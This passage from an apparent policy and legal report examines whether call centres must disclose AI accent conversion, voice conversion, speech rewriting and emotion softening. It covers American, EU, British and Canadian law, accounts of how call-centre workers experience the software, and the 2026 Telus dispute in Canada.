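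The worker wouldn't be legally responsible for the notice, because the Commission doesn't regard employees who follow instructions as separate deployers. The deployer is the company that decides whether and how to use the system. If a brand leaves this decision entirely to its outsourcer, the outsourcer is probably the only deployer, but a brand that orders the software for its calls may also be one. Fines for breaking any of these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, but a customer who doesn't know that software changed the worker's voice is unlikely to.

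Software that changes the emotion in a voice may trigger another duty, because deployers must tell people when they use AI to identify or infer those people's emotions from biometric data. SoftBank's SoftVoice, for example, has to analyse an angry customer's voice before softening it. If a European call centre used a similar product and this analysis counted as inferring anger, the centre would have to tell the customer. Inferring a worker's emotions could be illegal even if the worker were told, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace. A program that makes every worker sound cheerful, without first working out how they feel, might avoid both rules.

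### Coverage by degree of alteration

The table covers cases in which a human worker is speaking and nobody has told the customer about the software. In the rewriting cases, the software changes some of the worker's words and speaks the result in the worker's voice.

| Duty | Noise removal | Accent conversion | Voice conversion | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | No | No | No | No, unless software supplies nearly everything |
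| California's AB 1609 | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Maine's chatbot law | No | No | No | No, unless software supplies nearly everything |
| Utah's chatbot law | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| State companion laws | No | No | No | No |
| EU: notice of interaction with AI | No | No | No | Probably not |
| EU: machine-readable mark | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, but unsettled for spoken translation |
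| EU: deepfake label | No | Unsettled | Probably | Probably |

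## Do other laws already require honesty about altered speech?

Consumer law prohibits deception by any method, including a synthetic accent, so a company can be liable for misleading its customers even if no bot disclosure law covers it. It is much less clear whether the company must disclose that it uses AI to alter speech when nobody on the call has lied.

### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, which means likely to affect what she does or decides about a product or service. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company that uses accent conversion purely for clarity could break the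 law by accident.

The test is easy to apply if a worker in Manila tells a customer in Ohio "I'm just down the road" while selling her an internet plan. The statement is false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The company could argue that customers don't care where a salesperson is, but it would then have to explain why the worker made the claim.

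Every part of the test is harder to meet if the worker never mentions a location. First, the company must have done more than keep quiet. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC found that a manufacturer had acted unfairly but not deceptively when it failed to properly warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. The FTC reasoned that buyers may have any number of mistaken beliefs, and that a seller who says nothing misleading doesn't deceive them by failing to correct each one.

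A company that moves its call centre abroad without announcing it could rely on that reasoning. The reasoning is less helpful to a company that uses accent software, because the company produced the sound that misleads the customer. An artificial Ohio accent is arguably an implied claim about where the worker is. No court or regulator appears to have decided this point.

The closest Supreme Court case may be *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), about a television advertisement that appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper softened with shaving cream, but actually used plexiglass covered in sand. The Court upheld the FTC's view that the hidden substitution was deceptive, even if the cream could do what the advertisement claimed, because viewers thought they were seeing the proof for themselves. But it saw nothing wrong with filming mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio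 lights, as long as the advertiser doesn't offer the picture as proof of the ice cream's quality. A converted accent is probably like the mashed potato when a customer wants help restarting her router, but it is closer to the fake sandpaper if the company has advertised American support staff and the accent seems to confirm it.

The second part of the test, whether a reasonable consumer would be misled, depends on evidence. The FTC only needs to show that a significant minority of customers were misled. To gather evidence, a researcher could play recordings of converted calls to a few hundred people and ask where they thought the worker was.

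Materiality would probably decide most cases. The FTC infers materiality when a seller intended to make an implied claim, so a company that bought software because it makes workers "sound local" has created evidence against itself. A rise in sales after installation would be weaker evidence, since clearer speech could also explain it.

The company may not be able to defend itself by pointing out that some customers are prejudiced. In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), the Supreme Court held that buyers are entitled to get what they choose, even if their choice is "dictated by caprice or by fashion or perhaps by ignorance". The case involved sellers who passed off one kind of pine as another, and a court might hesitate to extend it to people's nationality. But the usual test for materiality doesn't separate customers' good reasons from bad ones, as a moral test could.

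The FTC also has no power over banks, or over phone companies when they act as common carriers, so it might be unable to act on the Ohio customer's call about her phone bill. Other federal regulators and state consumer laws cover much of what the FTC can't. Customers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states let them sue under a similar state law.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers both misleading actions and misleading omissions. A company can mislead through its overall presentation even if everything it says is correct, so the truth of the worker's words is not a complete defence. The directive specifically prohibits misleading consumers about after-sale customer assistance. An omission is misleading if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. In either case, the practice must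 be likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This includes decisions after the purchase, such as whether to use a contractual right, so the directive can cover a support call even when nothing is being sold.

Britain has kept similar rules, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Enforcement changed most. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken the rules, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

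Canada's Competition Act prohibits representations that are false or misleading in a material respect, and the test includes their general impression as well as their literal meaning. Someone could therefore argue that an altered accent misleads, but it would be harder to base a complaint on silence alone. The Act's telemarketing rules require callers to state whom they are calling for, what they are selling and why they are calling, but not where they are or what software they use. Since June 2025, private parties have been able to ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring a deceptive-marketing case. In principle, a union such as Unifor could now do that instead of complaining to a parliamentary committee.

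So the result for each call is much the same under all of these laws. Lying about location is probably illegal if the lie could affect a decision. Changing an accent without disclosing it is illegal only if someone can show that it gave customers a false impression about something that mattered to them. None of these laws contains a general duty to disclose accent software.

### Is a converted voice an "artificial voice"?

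American telephone law depends less on what customers believe. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main federal law against robocalls, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". With some exceptions, a company needs a person's consent before making such a call. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. If converted speech counted as an artificial voice, a call centre that made 10,000 such calls in a day without consent would be liable for at least $5 million.

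The Act wouldn't help the customer in Ohio, because she placed the call herself and the restrictions cover only outbound calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and cable companies, confirms this limit in its August 2024 proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*. The restrictions matter for sales and debt collection, where call centres also use accent software.

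The FCC had ruled on AI voices six months earlier, shortly after someone used a fake of President Biden's voice to call voters in New Hampshire and tell them to stay at home. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), it decided that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". The ruling doesn't discuss accent conversion, where a person is speaking and software changes how the speech sounds.

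The closest precedent is the soundboard, which lets a worker listen to the person on the line and reply by clicking on recorded phrases. The customer hears a fluent American voice instead of the worker's. In 2013, journalists at Time received sales calls from a "Samantha West", who insisted that she was a real person but kept answering in identical phrases. Alexis Madrigal suggested in The Atlantic that a worker abroad was probably choosing the recordings, partly to avoid an accent that Americans might object to. If so, call centres were using recordings to hide workers' accents years before they could convert the workers' own speech.

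In 2009, FTC staff told one company that the FTC's robocall rules didn't apply to its soundboard calls, because a live person controlled the recordings. They withdrew that advice in 2016, after learning that some workers were running several calls at once. NorthStar Alarm Services, which sold home-security systems, and the telemarketer Yodel Technologies then asked the FCC to exempt soundboard calls from the 1991 Act. The FCC refused in 2020. According to its 2024 ruling, it held that having a live worker choose the messages "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on artificial and prerecorded voices.

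This weakens a call centre's argument that a human was on the line. The 2024 ruling also allows no exemption for technology said to provide the equivalent of a live worker. An accent converter's output is synthetic, just as a cloned voice is.

In August 2024, the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to talk on the phone. This is further evidence that a live human's presence isn't enough to make a voice natural, because the proposal describes these users as "present and communicating" and they would otherwise not need an exemption. However, many of them type what they want to say, so their need for an exemption may not imply anything about someone who speaks into a microphone.

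Consumer groups urged the FCC to exclude assistive voices from the definition of "artificial voice" altogether (Saunders and Carter, 2024, *Reply Comments of National Consumer Law Center*). For other calls, they would require an AI disclosure when the call is likely to deceive people about who is calling or whether they are talking to a human. By that standard, a worker who uses accent conversion but keeps their own voice would probably not have to disclose it, unless hiding the worker's country counts as hiding the call's origin.

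There is also a good case that converted speech isn't artificial. A soundboard plays words that an actor recorded before the call, and the same clip can go to thousands of people. An accent converter produces nothing until the worker speaks. It doesn't let one worker handle several calls at once, so it doesn't make mass calling cheaper the way robocalls do. A test that treated all synthesized speech as artificial would also be too broad. It would cover ordinary mobile calls, because phones compress speech into a set of measurements and rebuild it at the other end.

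Accent conversion in the worker's own voice is probably not an "artificial voice", because the worker chooses and speaks every word live. A company's brand voice is more likely to count as one, because the customer hears a voice that belongs to nobody on the call. Rewriting is even more likely to count if the software supplies the sentence. When a voice bot leads an outbound call and a human only supervises, the FCC's reasoning clearly applies to the bot's part.

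The FCC hasn't settled the question since. It appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn its 2024 proposal, which would also require callers to announce AI-generated voices at the start of a call. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* describes the newest amendments, which took effect on 25 November 2026 and concern how people opt out of calls and how banks send fraud alerts. Even a clear FCC ruling might not settle the question, because the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of the Act.

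California's AB 2905, in force since January 2025, has a definition that fits accent conversion better, but the law deals with machines that dial numbers automatically and play a prerecorded message. Before the message starts, a caller must speak to the person in an unrecorded "natural voice", and AB 2905 requires the caller to reveal if the message uses a voice that AI has generated or significantly altered. A converted accent could easily count as significantly altered, but the disclosure rule doesn't cover a worker speaking live. If a worker made the announcement through an accent converter, though, people could dispute whether the voice was "natural".

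### Telling customers which country they have reached

In March 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone, mobile, cable and satellite-television companies to tell customers at the start of each call if a foreign call centre was handling it (*Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring*, 2026). In the FCC's sample announcement, the company names the country, tells the customer that she has "the right to have this call transferred" to someone in the United States, and asks whether she wants that. The company could not make her wait longer after a transfer than if it had sent her to an American call centre in the first place. The FCC also asks whether companies should have to make the announcement before moving a call abroad partway through.

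The FCC gives reasons other than prejudice for customers to want to know where a worker is. A customer who knows that a worker is abroad can refuse to read out her card number, ask how the company protects her data or request a transfer. She may also prefer companies that employ Americans. If the FCC is right that customers would act on this information, that is some evidence that location can be a material fact under the FTC's test, at least on calls that involve sensitive data.

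The announcement would correct the customer's belief about which country the worker is in, but it wouldn't tell her that software is changing the worker's voice. The worker could say "This call is being answered in the Philippines" through the accent converter, and the statement would still be true. Hearing an American accent, the customer may conclude that the worker grew up in California and moved to Manila. She would also have no reason to suspect that the software might have changed "correct the payment" to "collect the payment".

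Conversely, a location rule would not require an announcement if an employer used the same software to convert the accent of a worker in Texas who grew up in Manila, because the call never leaves the country. The rule therefore wouldn't work as a disclosure rule for accent conversion, but it would remove most of the reason to use the software to hide offshoring.

Another part of the proposal could increase demand for the software. The FCC wants workers at foreign call centres to be proficient in spoken and written "American Standard English", and lists regional pronunciation among the things that make calls hard to follow. A company might try to meet the spoken part of that standard with a converter, but that shouldn't be enough. The FCC also wants workers to understand American idioms and tone, and changing their vowels can't help with that.

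The proposal would apply only to industries the FCC regulates, so a bank, insurer or online shop could still say nothing. The FCC is also considering a cap, such as 30%, on the share of calls that go abroad, and a requirement to handle passwords and card details only in the United States. It asks for comments on the cost of moving staff and on whether mandatory announcements would violate companies' freedom of speech.

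Call centres fear that customers will avoid foreign workers once they can identify them. Contact Center Pipeline gives this warning about a related FCC proposal from October 2025, which would make a customer's phone show when an incoming call comes from abroad. It predicts that almost nobody would answer such calls from debt collectors, banks or health companies. Others in the industry worried that the system might misidentify callers. The prediction may be exaggerated, but it amounts to an admission that many customers care where a call comes from, which doesn't help a company argue that location is immaterial.

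The commissioners voted unanimously to open the proceeding, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*. The public had until 26 May to comment and until 22 June to reply (Bagg, Aqua and colleagues, 2026, *Client Alert Update*). The FCC appears not to have adopted final rules yet, but some companies are already bringing customer service jobs back. Keith (2026), in *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027*, reports that AT&T will serve its home internet, home phone and postpaid mobile customers from the United States by the end of 2027.

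The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would go further because it isn't limited to communications companies. According to the FCC's summary, workers would have to disclose their location at the start of each customer-service call, and customers could ask for a transfer to the United States. Companies would also have to tell customers when they were communicating with AI, and transfer them to a human in the United States if they asked. The AI disclosure requirement probably wouldn't cover accent converters, just as most state bot laws don't.

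Congress hasn't passed the bill. The Communications Workers of America was still campaigning for it in October 2026, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### Who answers for words the software changed?

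When software changes a worker's "I'll try to refund you today" to "I will refund you today", the customer may rely on money that doesn't arrive. The best-known case about an AI system's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after the journey, so the airline refused to pay.

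Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, gave him inaccurate information without taking reasonable care, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

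The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to rewriting. The company chose the software, the customer can't hear the original sentence, and she can reasonably believe what a human worker seems to tell her. Her case might be stronger than Moffatt's, since he could have followed the link. She would still have to prove carelessness, for instance that the company let the program rephrase promises without testing how it changed them.

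She might also argue that the altered sentence formed a contract. Courts faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when telegraph companies garbled business offers. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a timber seller in Maine offered laths at "two ten" and the telegram arrived without the "ten". The court held that the seller had to honor the lower price with the buyer because the seller had chosen to use the telegraph. An English court had reached the opposite result in *Henkel v Pape* (1870), where a clerk's error turned an order for three rifles into one for fifty and the buyer had to pay for only three.

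The American rule fits altered speech better. A telegraph company was independent of the sender, and people knew that telegrams could contain mistakes. But a call centre installs the software itself, may adjust its settings and usually hasn't told the customer about it.

The customer's main difficulty could be proving what she heard. If the company records the worker's microphone before the software changes the speech, the recording will contain "I'll try to refund you", and she will seem to have misheard or lied. To settle disputes fairly, a company that alters speech would have to keep a recording of what the customer heard.

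### When processing a call becomes wiretapping

Companies whose software processes a conversation can also face privacy claims. Federal law generally allows someone to intercept a call if one party agrees, but California requires everyone's consent in many situations and lets people claim $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of Verizon and other companies complained that Google's call-centre software had listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to workers. Google argued that it was just a tool of the companies that used it. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to continue because the customers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using their conversations for its own purposes, whether or not it did so.

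Under that approach, a claim depends on whose speech the software receives and where that speech goes. A claim against accent conversion on the worker's side would be weak, because the software processes the worker's speech and not the customer's, and Sanas says that the audio never passes through its servers. Software that changes the customer's accent has to process her voice, but a claim would still be difficult if everything stayed on the worker's computer and the vendor had no access to it. Agent-assist and translation services that send her words to the vendor's servers are more open to claims, especially if the vendor may use those words to improve its products. A customer who has heard only that the company may record the call could argue that she never agreed to let another company listen.

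## Does altering the voice protect workers or make them take part in a deception?

Indian and Filipino call-centre workers put on accents for foreign customers long before software could do it. Some also gave false names and claimed to be in the customer's country. Accent conversion saves workers the effort of changing how they speak, and it may spare them some abuse. But the employer normally decides whether to use it and what to tell customers about it, so workers can end up carrying out a deception they didn't choose.

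### Accents, names and locations before the software

In *Who's On the Line?* (2007), the sociologist Winifred Poster uses the term "national identity management" for the older practice, in which a company asks employees to take on a different nationality as part of the job. In SFGATE's *Buzzy Silicon Valley startup wants to make the world sound whiter* (2022), she says that many of the workers she studied pretended to be calling from the United States or Britain. Some stayed in character so thoroughly that they "wouldn't recognize their own family members" on the phone.

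*Phone Clones*, by Kiran Mirchandani, draws on a hundred interviews with workers in Bangalore, Delhi and Pune. Its chapter on language training has the subtitle "The Making of the Deficient Worker", which sums up a common complaint that such training teaches fluent English speakers that their English is faulty.

The sociologist A. Aneesh saw this training firsthand after taking a telemarketing job in Gurgaon, near Delhi. *Imperial Neutrality* describes the anguish of 13 recruits as they tried to suppress the accents they had grown up with. English is a mark of class in India, so correcting someone's English can humiliate them in a way that correcting their Hindi would not. Aneesh had earlier applied to be an accent trainer, but the interviewer complained that Aneesh sounded too American. She wanted a "neutral" accent, which she considered neither American nor British.

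The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh explains in an SAR profile, *Aneesh Aneesh*, that a worker imitating an American could mispronounce one common word, sound "completely fake" and lose the customer's trust. Many call centres therefore stopped teaching imitation. In *Global Place and Neutral Articulation*, Nielsen (2023) studied trainers in Delhi who teach speech that the industry labels "neutral" and "global". Software makes imitation practical again because the worker no longer has to remember how an American would say each word.

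### What workers said about pretending

For *Reconciling Dichotomous Demands*, Noronha and D'Cruz (2007) interviewed 18 telemarketers in Bangalore and Mumbai, whom they found through personal contacts because most call centres had refused to help. They explain that in the industry's early years, Indian workers had to copy the customer's accent, use a Western name and claim to be in the customer's country. By the time of the interviews, many client companies no longer saw a need for this. Some participants could use their own names and tell customers where they were. Others used a false name but could admit their location if asked, and some still had to claim to be outside India.

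The participants mostly accepted false names as part of the job. Customers often asked them to repeat their real names, which used up time they needed to make a sale. Those who claimed to be abroad had to keep up with the weather there, and some admitted feeling uneasy. They described worrying about being caught out by a question they couldn't answer, rather than feeling guilty about misleading the customer.

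Noronha and D'Cruz point out that these workers did not describe the role as a loss of self, though outside critics had. But the researchers also list false names among the sources of stress, and they think good pay made workers more willing to accept the role. One participant earned 10,000 to 12,000 rupees a month for "repeating 10 lines a day" and thought someone in a textile shop would make 3,000 at most.

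These answers also call for caution because Aneesh told Ilana Gershon that call-centre staff described their work more favourably in interviews than when Aneesh worked beside them. The acceptance that Noronha and D'Cruz found may therefore be partly politeness or pride. Their finding is still compatible with the dissociation that Poster describes, since most workers could treat pretending as routine while a few suffered badly from it.

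### The case that the software helps

Kartikeya Kumar, who works for Teleperformance in Gurgaon, used to hesitate before picking up the phone. According to the Washington Post's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025), he had tried to lose his accent by copying dialogue from Marvel films and singing along to Metallica. He is glad to have AI software that changes his accent. "Now the customer doesn't know where I am located," he said. "If it makes the caller happy, it makes me happy, too." The newspaper reports that at least 42,000 other Indian workers also use the software.

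In CX Today's *Teleperformance Uses AI to Neutralize Indian Call Center Agent Accents*, Krisp's chief executive, Davit Baghdasaryan, calls accent training stressful for many workers. Shawn Zhang told HR Reporter that customers' complaints about a friend's accent had appeared in the friend's performance reviews and lowered his pay.

The software could also open jobs to people whom call centres used to reject. In BusinessWorld's *AI accent tech to improve BPO service delivery*, a Sanas executive says that companies often hired, fired or promoted workers solely on their accents and can now judge them on talent. Transcom, a customer-service outsourcer, concedes that the industry's demand for perfect fluency locked out "large pools of talent". Both companies have a commercial interest in saying this, but it is plausible. Other workers may lose some of what these people gain, though. Bloomberg's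 *Humans and AI Bots Blur in the World's Call Center Capital* (2024) reports that call-centre work moved to the Philippines partly because Filipinos' accents are closer to American ones, and software reduces that advantage.

It is harder to say how much abuse the software prevents. The SFGATE reporter's cousin, who works at a call centre in Manila, can sound more American without any software, but customers still harass her regularly. She says some mockingly tell workers to speak English as soon as they find out the worker isn't American. Poster doubted in 2022 that even a flawless synthetic accent would help much, because customers could still tell they had reached an offshore call centre. Accent converters have improved since then, and fewer customers may be able to tell now.

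Mirchandani's research on Indian call centres traces customers' hostility to three causes: anger about American jobs moving abroad, the freedom to be racist on the phone without consequences, and workers' lack of power to solve problems. Accent conversion can't give a worker the authority to grant a refund. It can reduce hostility from the first two causes, but only if the customer doesn't realise that the worker is in India, which is the main difficulty with defending the software as protection. If the company tells customers about the software, it can still spare workers the frustration of repeating themselves, but much of its protection against racism depends on customers not knowing.

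### The case against it

Critics often say that the software makes workers sound white. The Washington Post quotes the phrase "digital whitewashing", and a research project hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles describes Sanas as altering voices to sound "white and American". The project's abstract raises the concern that automated assimilation will replace empathy as the normal response to bias. The project includes interviews with developers and workers, but the abstract gives no findings, so it does not yet show whether workers agree.

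Many Americans who aren't white speak with the accent that Sanas produces, so the criticism is about which way of speaking people treat as having no accent. Tom McEnaney, who has taught a class on the "white voice" at Berkeley, told SFGATE that Americans assume speech patterns associated with whiteness are "a neutral sound, a standard sound". SFGATE also reported that Sanas might one day offer a Southern drawl for customers in Louisville. Those customers already understand standard American English, so the drawl's only use would be to make the worker seem local.

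Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination, objects that the software reinforces the idea of a standard accent and does nothing to reduce the underlying bias. She thinks people need to hear a variety of accents to learn that such variety is normal. This fits the experiments in which listeners adjusted to an unfamiliar accent within minutes, since customers who never hear one get no practice. But it seems unfair to make a worker in Manila put up with insults so that customers can become more tolerant.

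Some workers may also want to keep their accents. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) interviewed people about synthetic voices and found that many regarded their accents as part of who they were. One asked, "Why can't I just have my own accent?" The interviewees were not call-centre workers, who may think of an accent at work as a kind of uniform. But a uniform is easier to notice, and a worker who hears only their own voice may forget that customers hear a different one.

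Workers may not get to choose whether to use the software. Sanas's president at the time, Marty Sarim, first told SFGATE that workers could turn it off, then confirmed in an email that the call-centre company would "hold the admin rights". Zhang favours letting people opt out, but acknowledges that some clients prefer to use it for everyone. According to an article from Help Scout, which makes customer-service software, an off switch may exist but a typical call centre probably wouldn't let anyone use it, and workers who relied on the software would have no speech training to take to their next job. By contrast, Noronha and D'Cruz's participants thought their training would help them in any industry.

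Workers may not get the time that the software saves either. Rest of World interviewed six Philippine workers about AI tools other than accent conversion, and they reported rising targets and more demanding work. One used to take at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift and now takes that many before lunch. If accent conversion shortens calls because people repeat themselves less, an employer could schedule more of them.

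### Who has asked the workers?

No independent survey of workers who use accent conversion appears to exist. Zhang says that many are sceptical at first but become more satisfied once they have used the software. He bases this on surveys that Sanas encourages its clients to run, and he gives no figures. Workers have a reason to be positive when their employer asks them about software it has just bought. Aneesh found that workers were guarded even with a sociologist, so they are probably more guarded with their boss.

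Research on other call-centre AI suggests that employers often consult workers only after deciding to adopt it. Pannini and Benassi (2026) found this in many cases when they surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres for *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*. Many representatives also suspected that emotion-scoring software was sensitive to accents, though managers and developers said it analysed only the technical content of calls. That fear could push workers towards accent conversion even if no customer had complained about their accents.

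In the Philippines, the workers' group BIEN Pilipinas has similar concerns about job losses and rigid AI scoring. One of its leaders pointed to a proposed resolution to investigate AI at outsourcing companies and workers' part in management decisions about it (Guanzon, 2026, *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*). Investigators could ask workers about accent conversion without their employer present.

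### When software calms the customer

SoftBank's SoftVoice, which makes an angry customer sound calmer to the worker, has a stronger claim to protect workers. SoftBank (2024) originally called it "Emotion Canceling". Since October 2026, Japanese law has required companies to protect their staff from abusive customers.

The benefit to workers is less certain than the figures make it seem, because they measure different things. SoftBank reports a 30% reduction in perceived anger, whereas Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) reports that pilot trials cut employees' "mental burdens" by over 30%. The software leaves the insults in, so a customer can sound much less angry while the worker remains just as upset by the words.

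A worker who knows that the software is on isn't being deceived, but the customer falsely believes the worker can hear how upset she is. Suppose her bank has frozen her account and she is calling for the third time. She raises her voice, the worker answers as if nothing were urgent, and she concludes that he doesn't care. She may then shout louder, which the software will also soften.

A SoftBank official told Asia News Network that it is hard to separate harassment from legitimate complaints, so it is effective to "remove just the upsetting element" and keep the content. But that means the software will also soften legitimate complaints, where the emotion can be part of the content. Fear can make a voice high and loud, much as anger does, so a program that works from pitch and intensity might make a frightened person who needs help quickly sound calm. SoftBank found no harm to call quality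 or handling times, but neither measure would show whether workers had missed a caller's distress.

Other emotion software has made this kind of mistake. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), one worker complained that a program rated customers' attitudes by volume alone and often labeled normal speech as hostile. Most of the workers ignored its labels because they could hear the customer's mood for themselves. Workers using SoftVoice might not be able to, because it changes the customer's voice.

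The customer should therefore know about the softening. Telling her wouldn't undo the protection, because knowing about the software doesn't help an abusive customer get past it. In this respect SoftVoice is easier to defend than accent conversion, which loses some of its protective effect once customers learn where the worker is. SoftVoice can already play automated warnings to abusive callers, and a company could mention the softening in those warnings or, better, before it starts. The worker should also have a button that restores the original voice. Giving workers permission to end abusive calls would also protect them, without altering anyone's voice.

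### What workers are owed

Workers need to know when software is changing their speech. If a customer objects to something a worker doesn't remember saying, the worker should be able to see at once that the software might be responsible. An on-screen indicator would be enough, as long as the employer couldn't turn on the software without also turning on the indicator.

Workers should also be able to switch the software off. Koval argues that each worker should decide, because one person may feel it erases their heritage while another finds it gives them confidence. An employer can reasonably require staff to speak in a way customers understand, but this doesn't justify changing the accent of someone customers already understand.

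Workers also need to be able to refuse accent conversion without losing pay. The union representatives whom Pannini and Benassi interviewed said that emotion scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. If accent conversion raises those scores, workers who keep their own accent could earn less. To give workers a real choice, an employer would have to prevent this, for instance by comparing workers only with others who use the same setting.

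Workers need access to recordings of both what they said and what the customer heard, so they can answer a complaint about words the software changed. They may also need the recordings to challenge an automated score, because a program that scores the converted speech may penalise a worker for a word the converter got wrong.

Finally, no employer should require workers to deny that the software is on, even if the company would rather customers didn't know. Some of Noronha and D'Cruz's participants faced a similar requirement to claim a false location. A worker can keep their nationality private and still answer "yes" when a customer asks whether software is changing their voice.

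## What should customers be told, when and by whom?

A company that changes its workers' accents, voices or words should tell customers aloud what it is changing before the conversation starts. It needn't announce that it removes background noise. A dispute in Canada in 2026 shows why the wording matters. The company involved promised customers clearer information, but it could keep that promise without mentioning accents.

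### The Telus dispute

Telus Digital runs call centres for its parent, the Canadian phone company Telus, and for other companies. In a June 2025 post, it described software from Tomato.ai as "AI-powered speech enhancement" that would "reduce accent-related friction", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*. The post seems to have attracted little attention at the time.

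Telecommunications unions raised the subject in Parliament on 30 April 2026. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), Roch LeBlanc of Unifor told MPs that at least one of the three big phone companies, which he didn't name, was masking offshore workers' accents. As evidence, he said overseas workers had demonstrated the software to union members on calls between staff. He wanted a ban on using AI to deceive Canadians, and a right to know when AI is in use and to talk to a human based in Canada. Nathalie Blais of the Canadian Union of Public Employees pointed to the American bill and the FCC proposal on offshore call centres and said Canada should do the same.

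Within a week the Globe and Mail had reported that the company was Telus. Other outlets' summaries of the Globe's story disagree about who heard the altered voices. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* reported that the software modified how workers sounded to Canadian customers. MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers* reported that the unions had described internal use, and that it was unclear whether customers heard the result. It also quoted a United Steelworkers official on an overseas worker who was "laughing about it, turning the accent masker on and off" while talking to a Telus employee. Rogers and Bell told the Globe that they didn't use such software and had no plans to. Reevely (2026), in *Accent-smoothing AI tools conceal customer-service outsourcing, unions allege*, asked Telus whether it used the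 tool itself and had not yet received an answer.

Telus's director of communications, Richard Gilhooley, told HR Reporter that the company used the software for clarity, but not currently on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada. This is compatible with what the unions told Parliament, since their examples came from calls between staff. His statement doesn't rule out past use, or use on calls that Telus Digital answers for other companies, some of whose customers may be Canadian. No public evidence settles whether Telus's own subscribers ever heard a converted accent, so reports claiming they heard one go beyond the evidence.

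Gilhooley also promised "clearer disclosure messaging" about AI on customer calls, including "tools designed to improve voice clarity and transmission quality". Telus could keep that promise by announcing that it uses AI to improve call quality, but that description would fit noise cancellation as well as an artificial accent. There is no public sign of the new message yet. In June, TELUS Digital (2026) announced a partnership with Cresta to supply AI agents and "augment" human ones, so a general message about AI may soon have to cover more.

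### What Ottawa has done since

The committee appears not to have published any findings on accent software. The government released its national AI strategy on 4 June. Geist (2026), a law professor, thought the government was right not to copy the EU's AI Act but found the lack of clear transparency requirements "harder to understand".

The Government of Canada (2026) then held a public consultation on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said in the announcement that Canadians need to know when content "has been generated or altered by AI", which would include converted speech. But in a video quoted in FIPA's *Human or AI bot?*, he asked "Are you interacting with AI or with a real person?" and whether AI had created something "or not". These either-or questions don't fit accent conversion well, because the customer is talking to a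 real person who chooses the words while AI generates the sound.

The government discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, from ISED, asks whether the aim should be to inform people whenever AI was involved, or only to help them identify AI content that misrepresents reality. A company would have to announce noise cancellation under the broader aim. The narrower one would require it to disclose an accent change that hides an offshore call centre, but perhaps not if customers already knew where the worker was.

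The government hasn't committed to either. The law firm Miller Thomson lists possible outcomes ranging from legislation to voluntary codes, and expects the government to publish a summary of the responses. Bills already before Parliament wouldn't help much. Bill C-34 concerns social media and some chatbots, and Bill C-36 concerns personal information. The *Regulating the Online Use of Deepfakes Act* (2026), a private member's bill, has not advanced since its first reading on 6 May, and a phone call isn't online in the usual sense. Geist's submission, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), focuses instead on AI companies' safety policies, their training data and government demands for users' data.

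In April, a different Commons committee called for standard, visible labels on AI content, according to CKOM. Customers couldn't see such labels during a phone call. For now, Canadian companies can decide what to announce, as long as they don't break the general law on misleading customers.

### Who should decide, and what should they disclose?

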